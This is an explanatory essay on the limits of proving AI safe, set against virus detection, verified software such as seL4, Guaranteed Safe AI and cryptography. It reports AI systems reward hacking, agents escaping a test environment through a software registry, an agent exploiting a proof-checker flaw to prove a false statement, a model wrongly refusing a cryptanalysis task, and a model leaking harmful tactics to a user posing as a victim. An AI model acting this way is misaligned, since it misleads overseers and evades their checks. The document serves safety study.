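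His second claim is that safe systems have measure zero among all possible settings of a network's parameters. A random setting would then be safe with probability zero, just as a random point on a page has no chance of falling exactly on a given line. To prove this, he considers a network with at least the required safety margin and asserts that an arbitrarily small change can push the margin below the requirement. This is true only of a network that has exactly the required margin. A network with a larger margin stays safe under any small enough change, so other safe networks surround it. In Agarwal's example, the aligned systems make up 5% of the range.

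Yao's own simulation also contradicts the claim. He generated 50,000 random policies, or rules for choosing outputs, and 0.372% of them had an error rate below 1%. If such policies had measure zero, he should have found none. He tries to extend his results from perfect safety to any positive tolerance with a further theorem, but its proof treats the systems that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, when the reverse is true. If the theorem were correct, the set of systems that fail at most 100% of the time, which includes every system, would have measure zero.

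Even a correct proof that safe systems are rare would show little about whether training finds them, because training adjusts parameters step by step towards better scores rather than picking them at random. Only one of the 2^(2^m) possible yes-or-no functions of m bits correctly identifies even numbers, yet a network with a single unit can learn it from examples. To argue that training never reaches the safe systems, Yao assumes that they form an extremely thin set and that typical training paths miss sets that thin. These assumptions nearly amount to the conclusion. His theorems give no reason to think that a system selected by training is unsafe or hard to check.

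### The cost of reaching agreement

A better-founded argument allows for some error in its definition of success. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M tasks. Each task has D possible situations and a function that rates each one between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information. They exchange messages until, on each task, any two agents' expected ratings differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the main results, the agents are honest and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi explained this idealisation in a June 2026 talk by saying that if something is inefficient even for ideal agents, people should avoid it in practice.

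He proved that even when some error is allowed, there are tasks and beliefs for which agents must exchange on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, whatever procedure they follow. Here M is the number of tasks, N is the number of agents, and ε is the error tolerance. Doubling the number of tasks doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Raising the tolerance a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, lowers the bound by only two-thirds.

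However, the bound is small for modest numbers. With 10 objectives, 100 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 660,000 bits, roughly the size of a small photograph, although the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. The bound becomes impractically large when the number of objectives (M) is enormous, for instance if every situation needs its own objective. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and that developers should seek consensus on a small set. The number of objectives needed may range from a few for a coding assistant to many for an AI that advises a government.

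A second bound, on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), also grows with the number of situations, D. Here ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. The bound applies to a narrower class of procedures, in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually and the agents construct a common starting belief in a particular way. If the situations are all the prompts a model could receive, D is far too large for any computer to handle. But the term containing D disappears if the agents start with the same beliefs, and nobody has measured ν for people and a model trained on their writing.

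Nayebi also showed that the agents can always reach agreement. If they have unlimited computing power, the length of the procedure grows in proportion to D. In an example with limited computing power, two agents had one task, a shared starting belief and very loose tolerances, and their conversation had to pass for one between ideal reasoners. The estimated number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one particular procedure, so a much quicker one may exist.

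His other main conclusion is that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when the number of situations is large. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting gaps in an evaluation, without doing what the evaluators wanted. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reports that the behavior persists from one generation of models to the next, in forms such as flattering users and making answers longer.

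The proof concerns two agents who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. If their beliefs differ by a small amount ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before exchanging a useful message. Nayebi lets this difference shrink exponentially as the number of situations, D, grows, so with 50 situations the agents would need about 5 × 10^21 samples. The proof shows that sampling can miss rare cases, but it does not model a system that seeks them out and exploits them. Without such a system, a very rare situation barely affects an average score, although a single failure there could still be disastrous. The word "inevitable" therefore depends on the further assumption that training pushes the system towards whatever its overseers have missed.

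According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), if a system can adopt any policy, then no measured reward is a safe substitute for the true one, apart from trivial cases, because some change of policy will raise the measured reward and lower the true one. Developers can respond by restricting the policies available to the system, by limiting how hard they optimise, or by using methods that don't optimise a reward.

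Nayebi advises overseers to concentrate on "safety-critical slices" rather than cover every situation evenly, with adversarial tests and a separate error limit for each slice. Suppose that an agent makes an unauthorised payment in one session in 100,000, and that its developer can review 10,000 sessions. A random sample will contain 0.1 such sessions on average. If 1% of sessions involve payments and the reviewers choose only from those, they will find 10 on average. But the developer has to know in advance which sessions are critical, and the reviewers will miss anything that goes wrong in the others.

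### Advice that helps both sides

Even if people agreed on objectives, an AI might not know who is asking for its help. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked the model Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they posed as someone who expected to be the target of such behavior and wanted to prepare, it listed tactics with examples, which a bully could use equally well. They wanted to know whether a sufficiently capable AI could always find advice that helps the victim without helping a bully.

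In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a much more capable AI advises them. Mattsson and colleagues proved that three conditions cannot all hold:

- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
- The AI gives everyone the same advice, because it can't tell the players apart.

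The defender's best strategy in such a game is often a random mix, such as guarding one gate 60% of the time and another 40%. An attacker who knows this mix can see which attacks do best against it. He must then choose among those attacks in proportions that make the defender's options equally good for her. In almost all games, these proportions are the only solution to a set of linear equations, so he can find them easily.

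The theorem is robust with respect to its second condition, which is easy to meet because fully helpful public advice gives the attacker his best strategy in every game. The first condition is strict, because the advice has to be perfect. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that an AI could give slightly inaccurate advice instead, but they don't calculate how much protection this would provide, and they expect competition between developers to discourage it. The main theorem also assumes that the players can solve linear equations but not whole games, although ordinary software can often solve whole games. A second version avoids this weakness by using a security game in which finding the attacker's best strategy is NP-hard.

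A defender who follows the advice also keeps some protection, because her best strategy guarantees her a certain average result however well the attacker plays. People who never saw the advice have no such guarantee. In the bullying example, that includes any coworker who didn't think to ask.

The researchers then gave the AI better information instead of more computing power. In one game, a treasure lies in one of two places and each player searches one of them. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each player averages 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, her average rises to 3/4. If it tells both players, each averages 1/2 again.

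Withholding some information can help the defender even when all advice is public. Another game has four equally likely situations. Public knowledge of the truth helps the defender in two of them and the attacker in the other two. Full disclosure leaves the defender's average at 1/2. If the AI reveals only the two situations that favour the defender, her average rises to 3/4. But finding the best disclosure policy can be NP-hard.

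An adviser can also harm the person it is trying to help, in games where one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender gets a payoff of 2. An AI that wants to help the defender will announce that she is strong whenever this is true, because the news deters the attacker. When the AI is silent, the attacker can therefore infer that she is weak, and he launches a major attack. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI could avoid this by committing in advance to say nothing in either case.

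Developers can also abandon the third condition and find out who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues note that companies already restrict some of their most advanced models to approved users, at least at first. An AI could also ask questions that a real victim would find easy to answer. How well this works depends on what the AI can verify and how hard it is for an attacker to pretend. Filters are another common safeguard, but Großmann notes proven limits on filtering both prompts and outputs.

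### Which results a developer can use

Nayebi's first bound gives the most useful figure because it relates the effort needed to reach agreement to the number of objectives and agents at a stated tolerance. It can't be used to estimate the effort a real project would need, since it describes a worst case and omits a constant. Agarwal's gap of 1/(2(n + 1)) is exact, but a developer can avoid it by choosing queries that suit the specification or by reading the parameters. The payoffs in Mattsson and colleagues' games are also exact. Real conflicts won't match them, but the games show how private access and selective disclosure can change who benefits.

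Yao's complexity theorem rules out only an ideal, a fast and infallible check for perfect safety. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues against another ideal, a fixed verifier that can certify every instance of acceptable behaviour, however complex. His proof shows that a verifier cannot prove that very complex records are complex, but it seldom needs to. For example, it can read a car's speed from a record of any complexity and confirm that the speed is below the limit. Hasan also suggests that the system attach a proof to each output, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. This is still a good suggestion where the rules are precise.

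A company about to release an agent that can make payments could act on several of these suggestions by stating which inputs its guarantees cover, focusing its reviewers on payments, and offering detailed security advice only to vetted customers. It would not have to revise its estimate of how often the agent fails, because none of these proofs establishes a minimum failure rate for a trained system.

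## Virus detection, verified software and plans to verify AI

In 1984 Fred Cohen, a doctoral student in California, proved that no detector can correctly identify every computer virus, a program that changes other programs to include a copy of itself. Companies have still sold virus detectors since then. Other engineers learned to prove that particular programs do what they should, and some researchers now hope to do the same for AI.

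### Cohen's proof

The argument in Cohen (1984), *Cure of Computer Viruses*, has the same structure as Strachey's. A program runs a supposedly perfect virus detector on its own text, then infects another program only if the result is "not a virus", so the detector is wrong either way.

Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, derives the same result from the halting problem. The proof uses the same two-line construction as CSER, in which an arbitrary program P runs first and the harmful step, here infecting a file, follows. P might itself be a virus, which would spoil the argument, so Evans first alters P to write only to temporary copies of files, which the computer later destroys. The altered program stops exactly when the original does, but it can't infect anything. This alteration works for every program, including those that a detector gets wrong, so one step of the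 impossibility proof is also a method of protection. However, it also prevents useful programs from saving their work.

Cohen concluded that defenders can detect any particular virus and attackers can evade any particular detector. His sample virus marked each infected file with the line "1234567" to avoid infecting it twice. A scanner that refuses to run files beginning with that line stops this virus until an attacker who knows about the scanner changes the mark to "123456". He also described a virus that adds random, useless statements to each new copy so that the copies look different.

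Cohen thought that detecting viruses by their behaviour was undecidable too. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into a runnable program, counts as a virus under his definition if it compiles a new version of itself. Whether a given use is an attack depends on the input. Evans, however, sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural detector couldn't be perfect. The two are discussing different tasks. If someone can state exactly which actions are forbidden, a monitor can block each one when a program attempts it, without predicting anything. Cohen's difficulty is that an update and an infection may both rewrite a program file, and nobody has a precise rule that separates them.

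*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) described "isolationism", under which people never exchange programs, as the only provably safe policy at the time. Cohen considered this unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. In 1984 he had already suggested the alternative, which was to catch many viruses while accepting that some would be missed and that there would be some false alarms.

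### How much malware gets through

An antivirus product compares files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware (harmful software). It also watches running programs and stops any that behave like malware, such as one that encrypts hundreds of documents in a minute. Operating systems isolate programs by limiting which files and devices each can reach. Software companies release updates that fix the flaws attackers use, and computer owners keep backups.

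Cohen pointed out that a user can remove a virus without identifying it, by deleting every file written after it arrived. Restoring a backup made before then has much the same effect.

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tried 20 consumer products on 10,000 recent malware samples. With an internet connection, the products recognised 96.8% of the samples on average by scanning the files, missing about 320. The testers then ran the missed samples so that the products could react to the malware's behaviour. This raised the average protection rate to 99.79%, with about 21 samples still getting through.

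The products missed between 2 and 91 malware samples, and raised between 2 and 54 false alarms on a separate set of clean files. Products that missed fewer samples didn't always raise more false alarms. Kaspersky's product missed 3 samples and raised 2 false alarms, while Panda's missed 83 and raised 54.

The testers stopped collecting samples a month before the test, so the companies had time to study them. New malware written to evade one product would probably get past it more often. AV-Comparatives notes that companies keep part of their detection on their own servers, which prevents malware writers from adapting to it quickly.

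Losses continue despite these defences. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a UK government study, found that 81% of businesses had up-to-date malware protection and 74% kept backups with a cloud service. In the same survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Most of these businesses had received phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Only 1% reported ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive incident at £0, and 95% put it at £4,000 or less. The survey does not count attacks that nobody noticed, and it measures rare, expensive incidents poorly.

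In the United States, people reported to the FBI that they lost $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, up 26% in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up 85% of this. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, lists investment scams as the costliest type, at $8.6 billion. Reported ransomware losses were only $32.3 million, though the FBI warns that many victims leave out downtime and repairs (Security Point Break, 2026). A perfect virus detector would therefore prevent only a small part of the reported losses, because most come from deceiving people.

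The reported total is about $60 for each person in the country, and people haven't stopped using computers because of it. Most of the losses are small or spread over many victims, and some can be reversed. An FBI team that tries to stop fraudulent transfers froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake in the cases it handled. A protection rate of 99.79% would be much less reassuring if the remaining 0.21% included harm that backups and frozen payments couldn't undo.

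### Proving things about programs anyway

Antivirus companies have to deal with whatever programs attackers write, but engineers writing their own software can choose to write programs that are easy to check. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, and its users avoid undecidability in several ways.

One way is to accept false alarms. A static analyser examines a program's text without running it. Suppose a program sets a variable d to 1 for new customers and to −1 for everyone else, and then divides 10 by d. The program can never divide by zero. But an analyser that tracks only each variable's range will record that d lies between −1 and 1. That range includes zero, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero.

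The warning is wrong, but the method is sound, meaning that it never misses a real division by zero, because the range always contains every value d could take. Agarwal's test on a small neural network used the same idea. An analyser that recorded the exact values, −1 and 1, would give no warning about this program, but it would need more time and memory and would still raise false alarms about other programs.

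Specialised analysers can do far better than this example suggests. In 2003 an analyser called Astrée proved that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors such as division by zero, and it raised no false alarms. Its designers had adapted it to that family of programs, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on others.

Engineers can also restrict the programming language. If a language's only loop is "repeat n times", with n fixed before the loop begins, every program in it stops. A programmer can still use the language to sort a list or calculate a payroll, but can't write a search that continues until it finds something.

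The remaining option is to prove that one particular program is safe. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, as CSER's researchers pointed out about containment. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to find an *invariant*. An invariant is a statement that is true when the program starts, that no step can make false, and that rules out the harm in question.

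For example, a program might manage a bank account that starts at zero, adding deposits and refusing any withdrawal larger than the balance. The invariant is that the balance is not negative. This is true at the start, and neither a deposit nor a withdrawal that the program allows can make it false. These checks cover every possible sequence of transactions, which no amount of testing could do. But no algorithm finds a suitable invariant for every safe program, so somebody has to look for one each time, which can take years for a large program.

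### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with one another, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proved that seL4's code always behaves as its specification describes. Provided the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

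seL4 is small. It had 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which consists of direct instructions to the processor. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C, and a computer checked all of it. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Of those, 9 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the team estimated that the proof for another kernel of this kind would take about 6. The work also uncovered 144 defects in the C code that earlier testing had missed.

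The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the machine and the hardware worked correctly, and that people had written the right specification. Later work reduced both kinds of assumption. By 2013, researchers had proved that the compiled program matches the C code on certain processors, so users no longer had to trust the compiler there. They had also proved that the specification prevents a program from changing or reading data without permission, if the system's owner has set the permissions properly. That gave people a reason to believe the specification was good, since it implied things they wanted.

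Some attacks fall outside the assumptions and can work even if the verified code has no errors. Spectre and Meltdown, published in 2018, can uncover secrets from the traces a processor leaves when it works ahead on instructions it may not need. An attacker reads these traces by measuring how long operations take, and seL4's proofs about secrecy don't cover timing. Rowhammer repeatedly reads one part of a memory chip until bits change in the part next to it, which violates the assumption that memory keeps what a program stored there. A device such as a network card may also be able to write to memory without going through the kernel.

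The proof still gave substantial protection. In a US military research programme, professional hackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer system. seL4 separated that part from the flight controls, and the hackers couldn't get past seL4. This was a single exercise, but ordinary operating systems often fail to contain attackers in this situation.

Kang and Kim list four reasons a system that has been proved safe may still be unsafe. The software that checks the proof may have a bug. The mathematical theory behind the proof may be inconsistent. The formal definition of safety may not mean what people intended. The deployed system may be able to do things that the model of it can't. Mathematicians use the same checkers and theories for thousands of proofs, so they have many chances to find errors in them. But someone has to compare each new system with its model,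 and attackers look for the differences. Spectre and Rowhammer exploited such differences, and so did the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 through a software registry that the testers had treated only as a source of downloads.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of methods that would extend verification to AI systems acting in the physical world. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, summarises the design. A powerful AI doesn't act directly. It submits its outputs to a system with three parts:

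- The world model describes what could happen as a result of each output.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable, or how likely they may be.
- The verifier checks whether an output meets the specification according to the world model.

The result can be a number, such as a proof that the chance of a certain accident is at most 1%.

Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a chemical tank. The specification requires the tank to stay below 50°C, and it is now at 40°C. According to the world model, the temperature rises by 1 to 3°C a minute when the cooling is off. The AI proposes to turn the cooling off for three minutes to save electricity. The tank could reach 49°C at most, so the verifier approves. The verifier would reject a four-minute shutdown, because the tank could reach 52°C.

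The model doesn't have to predict the temperature exactly. If the real rise is 2 degrees a minute, a four-minute pause would have been safe and refusing it wastes a little electricity, but nothing overheats. Ammann calls such a model a "sound overapproximation", meaning it covers everything that could really happen and perhaps more. If the model were instead that the rise exceeds 3 degrees a minute in at most 1% of cases, the verifier could prove that a three-minute pause has at most a 1% chance of overheating the tank.

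All of this depends on the model having the right limits. If a reaction in the tank heats it by 5 degrees a minute, three minutes without cooling will bring it to 55°C, even though the proof is still mathematically valid. Ammann would add a monitor that compares the real system with the model. After the first minute, it would read 45°C, above the model's maximum of 43°C, and turn the cooling back on. This works if one minute is soon enough and the cooling is strong enough to counter the reaction.

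The chance of harm is at most the chance of harm if the model is right, plus the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose the proof gives a one-in-a-million chance of harm if the model is right, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. This upper limit is then just over 1%, and improving the model could lower it far more than improving the proof.

Guarantees that cover a short time are easier to obtain. In one design that Ammann describes, a simple and reliable controller stands by while the advanced AI is in charge. The verifier only has to confirm, every few moments, that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than prove that the AI will keep it safe indefinitely. This suits a tank or an aircraft, but it is much less helpful if an AI publishes something dangerous, because no backup controller can undo the publication.

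### Dickson's critique and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that strong guarantees of this sort won't be available soon for the AI threats that matter most. Its first example is the *Perseverance* rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers had used a verification tool to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, according to an analysis that Dickson cites. By those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

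His second example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Proving that it will never make anything harmful would require a model of what any given sequence could do to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need detailed data on the body's starting condition, which nobody knows how to collect.

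Dickson adds that even with such a proof, a buyer would have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot check what is running on the server.

Supporters replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than theirs. Martinez Suñe pointed out that the specification may itself contain probabilities, so the aim is a known limit on the risk, not a failure rate of zero. A commenter on Dickson's post noted that Dalrymple and colleagues had given narrower examples, such as a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. The machine can compare each order with a list and refuse any that match, which doesn't require simulating a human body.

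This reply makes the proposal more practical, but the proposal then protects against less. A machine with a list won't make smallpox, but it may make a new virus that isn't on the list. A proof that covered new viruses would need the biology that Dickson describes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared what some of these proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

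Ammann's answer about cautious models is convincing for the tank, where a few numbers describe everything that matters. It is harder to apply to people. One reader of Ammann's reply asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a verifier would need to confirm that an AI's messages won't manipulate anyone. A model that allowed for every possible reaction to a message would be sound, but the verifier would then have to block every message. Another reader argued that people who believe they have a guarantee have no reason to plan for monitors. That objection is weaker, because the guarantee applies only to the model, and the monitor is there in case the model is wrong.

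### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest public test of these ideas. Technical Area 1 of the programme would produce tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Technical Area 2 would develop a general-purpose method for using those tools with the most capable AI systems.

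ARIA cancelled Technical Area 2 before choosing everyone who would do the work. Its *Safeguarded AI* page describes this as part of a "strategic pivot". In an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's director recalled that a colleague had suggested simply stopping, and that the agency's chief executive quickly agreed. ARIA instead expanded Technical Area 1, which had concentrated on controlling physical systems, to cover mathematical assurance for a wider range of uses, including software and hardware.

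By May 2026 the programme had a new thesis that applied these tools to cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI and to its judgment about where the programme could do the most good. It did not report that the original design had failed. But the cancellation removed the part of the programme that would have tried the whole design on leading AI systems, so its central claim remains largely untested. The new focus is also easier to defend against Dickson's critique, because engineers can describe software far more precisely than a human body.

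### Proofs written by AI

The revised ARIA *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* predicts that "fleets of AI agents" will produce verified software much faster than people can. As an example of what agents can already do with ordinary code, it reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs by itself, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

AI now writes proofs on a large scale too. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems and published more than 700 manuscripts of proofs in October 2026. Many came with versions for Lean, a programming language whose core program, or kernel, checks each step of a proof. Because of this check, people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or understand how it found it, which makes proof-writing an unusually safe task to give an AI.

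The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or roughly half a working day per line. If AI cut the work of proving a hundredfold, the whole project would fall from about 22 person-years to 2.4, nearly all of it spent designing and writing the kernel. The savings could be greater over the life of a program, since changes to the code often break its proof and somebody has to repair it. Developers who could never have afforded a proof for a payment system or a sandbox might then be able to.

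Using AI to make proofs easier to produce doesn't change what is provable. If a program is unsafe, no correct proof of its safety exists. Even when a statement has a proof, a search may not find it. Kang and Kim showed that any search with a time limit must miss infinitely many provable statements, however well an AI guides it. A developer whose AI finds no proof therefore can't tell whether the program is unsafe or the search was too short. The developer can still refuse to run the program, as any sound safety check would require, or rewrite it in a form that is easier to prove safe.

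The checker also becomes a more attractive target. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed a flaw in its kernel that someone had found with the help of an OpenAI model. A later version fixed three more that OpenAI had reported after having AI systems attack the kernel. An OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of these three to prove a false statement. A human mathematician has little reason to look for such flaws, but training may reward an AI for every proof the checker accepts, and exploiting a flaw may be easier than finding a real proof. Kang and Kim suggest checking each proof again with a separately written program, keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect, or proving the kernel correct.

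People still have to decide what to prove. An AI can draft a specification, but someone has to judge whether it describes what they want, and an error in it can make a flawless proof worthless. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, which it has, but doubted that it would help much with modelling the world or specifying harm. AI may well speed up the writing of models, as Ammann hopes, but a kernel like Lean's can only check that a conclusion follows from a model. People have to compare the model with the world to find out whether it is true.

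For an AI company, the most promising things to verify are therefore the ordinary programs around a model. The rule "no payment leaves without a signed approval" is short enough for a person to read and agree with. An AI could write a program that enforces the rule, and a proof that it does, for much less than such a proof used to cost. The proof would not show that the signer understood what they were approving, or that the model described the payment honestly.

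## Cryptography without perfect secrecy

Engineers can prove that a program encrypts every message before sending it, but that doesn't prove that an outsider can't break the encryption. A theorem from 1949 implies that perfect secrecy is impractical for almost all everyday uses. Banks and governments rely on encryption anyway, though nobody has proved that the kinds they use are secure. Anyone who hopes to control AI without a guarantee could cite this as a precedent.

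### The price of perfect secrecy

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, usually a secret that the sender and receiver share. Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) defines secrecy as perfect if intercepting the scrambled text doesn't change how likely an eavesdropper considers each possible message. Shannon allowed her unlimited time and assumed that she knows everything about the system except the key. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", because an enemy will probably find out how the system works eventually.

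The one-time pad meets this definition. Its key is a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender compares the message with the key bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The message 1011 and the key 0110 give the scrambled text 1101. The receiver repeats the operation with the same key to recover 1011. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns only the message's length, because each of the 16 possible four-bit messages would produce 1101 under exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely.

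Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Suppose a system has 16 possible messages but only 8 keys. An eavesdropper can try every key on the scrambled text, and each key turns it back into at most one message. She can then rule out at least 8 of the 16, so she has learned something about the message. In practice, a random key must therefore be at least as long as all the text it will ever protect.

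Using a pad twice breaks this rule. If the sender encrypts a second message, 0011, with the same key, the result is 0101. The two scrambled texts differ only in their first bit, and so do the two messages, because the key cancels out. An eavesdropper who knows or guesses one message can work out the other.

An hour of video might take up a gigabyte, so the sender would first have to deliver a gigabyte of fresh key by some secure route. The textbook *Cryptography* (Stinson, 1995) explains that this problem limited the one-time pad's commercial use, although soldiers and diplomats have used it.

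When the key is shorter than the message, an eavesdropper with unlimited time usually needs very little encrypted text to work out what it says. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10^26 keys, yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of encrypted English have only one sensible solution. His formula gives about 55 letters for a 128-bit key, a common length today. Most messages are longer than that, so in principle the eavesdropper could recover them from the encrypted text alone.

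### Security against a limited attacker

Shannon also discussed "practical secrecy", noting that two systems an enemy could break in principle may take very different amounts of work to break. Cryptographers made practical secrecy their goal. Stinson suggests calling a system computationally secure if even the best method of breaking it takes at least some very large number of operations. Later definitions add a probability, requiring that no attacker with a given amount of computing power has more than a given small chance of success. The chance can't be zero, because any attacker might guess the key on the first try.

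A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tried 10^21 keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all, and in any one year would have about one chance in 11 billion of finding the right one. Adding ten bits to the key makes the search 1,024 times longer and puts very little extra burden on the user.

These figures hold only if an attacker can do no better than guessing, and nobody has proved this for any short-key cipher in common use. The security of these ciphers depends on hardness assumptions, which are unproved claims that some problem takes too much computing to solve. RSA, a widely used system from 1977, relies on the apparent difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product.

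A proof without such assumptions would settle one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers it can check quickly. An attacker who has a message and its encrypted form can quickly check a proposed key by seeing whether it turns one into the other. If P equalled NP, she could also find the key quickly. A proof that she can't would therefore show that P differs from NP, which nobody has managed to do. (Strictly, the argument concerns ciphers whose keys can grow without limit, because "quickly" refers to how the work grows.)

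Even a proof that P differs from NP wouldn't be enough to show that practical ciphers are secure. It would show that some problems in NP have hard instances, but a cipher is secure only if almost every random key is hard to find. Similarly, the worst-case theorems about verifying AI don't show that verification is hard in typical cases.

Hardness assumptions can also be wrong. OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science relied on. The hypothesis implies that the work needed to solve the hardest cases of Boolean satisfiability grows exponentially with the number of variables. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review reported breaks, mentions in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the refutation has already led to slightly faster attacks on some systems built on lattices, which are regular grids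 of points in many dimensions.

### Why people trust unproved ciphers

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny and to change after new discoveries, rather than from an absence of attacks. She won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. NIST, the US standards agency, takes roughly this approach by publishing candidate designs and letting anyone attack them for years before it chooses a standard.

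Cipher designers also leave a safety margin. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001, scrambles data by repeating one operation, called a round. With a 128-bit key it uses 10 rounds, and researchers practise attacks on versions with fewer. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had sped up the best attack on 7-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt about 4 × 10^31 texts of the attacker's choosing, and the full cipher has three more rounds.

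The margin mattered more for LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best previously known attack on a 13-round version needed about 2^86 steps, far too many to carry out. The same model found one that takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, though it does not work on the full 24 rounds. A designer who had stopped at 13 rounds because the known attacks were impractical would have had an insecure cipher.

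The AES result also shows how little a failed search can prove. At first, the model refused to work on the problem and claimed that nobody could improve on the known attacks. A researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas, and it found one within days. If he had accepted the first answer, he might have taken it as evidence that AES was stronger than it is.

Finally, confidence comes from having a plan to replace any algorithm that is broken. Security specialists call this crypto-agility, and it starts with an organisation knowing where it uses each algorithm. CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematics so that breaking one doesn't expose the data.

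### SIKE and HAWK

A large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines, could break RSA. NIST has therefore spent about a decade choosing "post-quantum" replacements, and several candidates have failed.

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, failed completely. In July 2022, weeks after NIST had advanced it to a fourth round of review, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Longer keys would not have fixed the problem, because the attack's running time grew too slowly with key length. The attack used a theorem published in 1997, before anyone had designed SIKE.

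HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic researcher, who was not a specialist in lattices, used Claude Mythos Preview to analyze it. In about 60 hours, and for about $100,000, the model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited and turned it into an attack. One of the model's agents had judged the key idea infeasible before a second agent made it work. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published the attack on July 28. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

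Anthropic described the attack as effectively cutting HAWK's key strength in half. Key strength is measured in bits, so halving it reduces the number of guesses needed to its square root. For a system with 128-bit strength, that means 1.8 × 10^19 guesses instead of 3.4 × 10^38. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, slightly more than half as many bits. At a billion steps a second, the attack would take under five minutes instead of about 585 years. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the original strength, but HAWK would then lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive.

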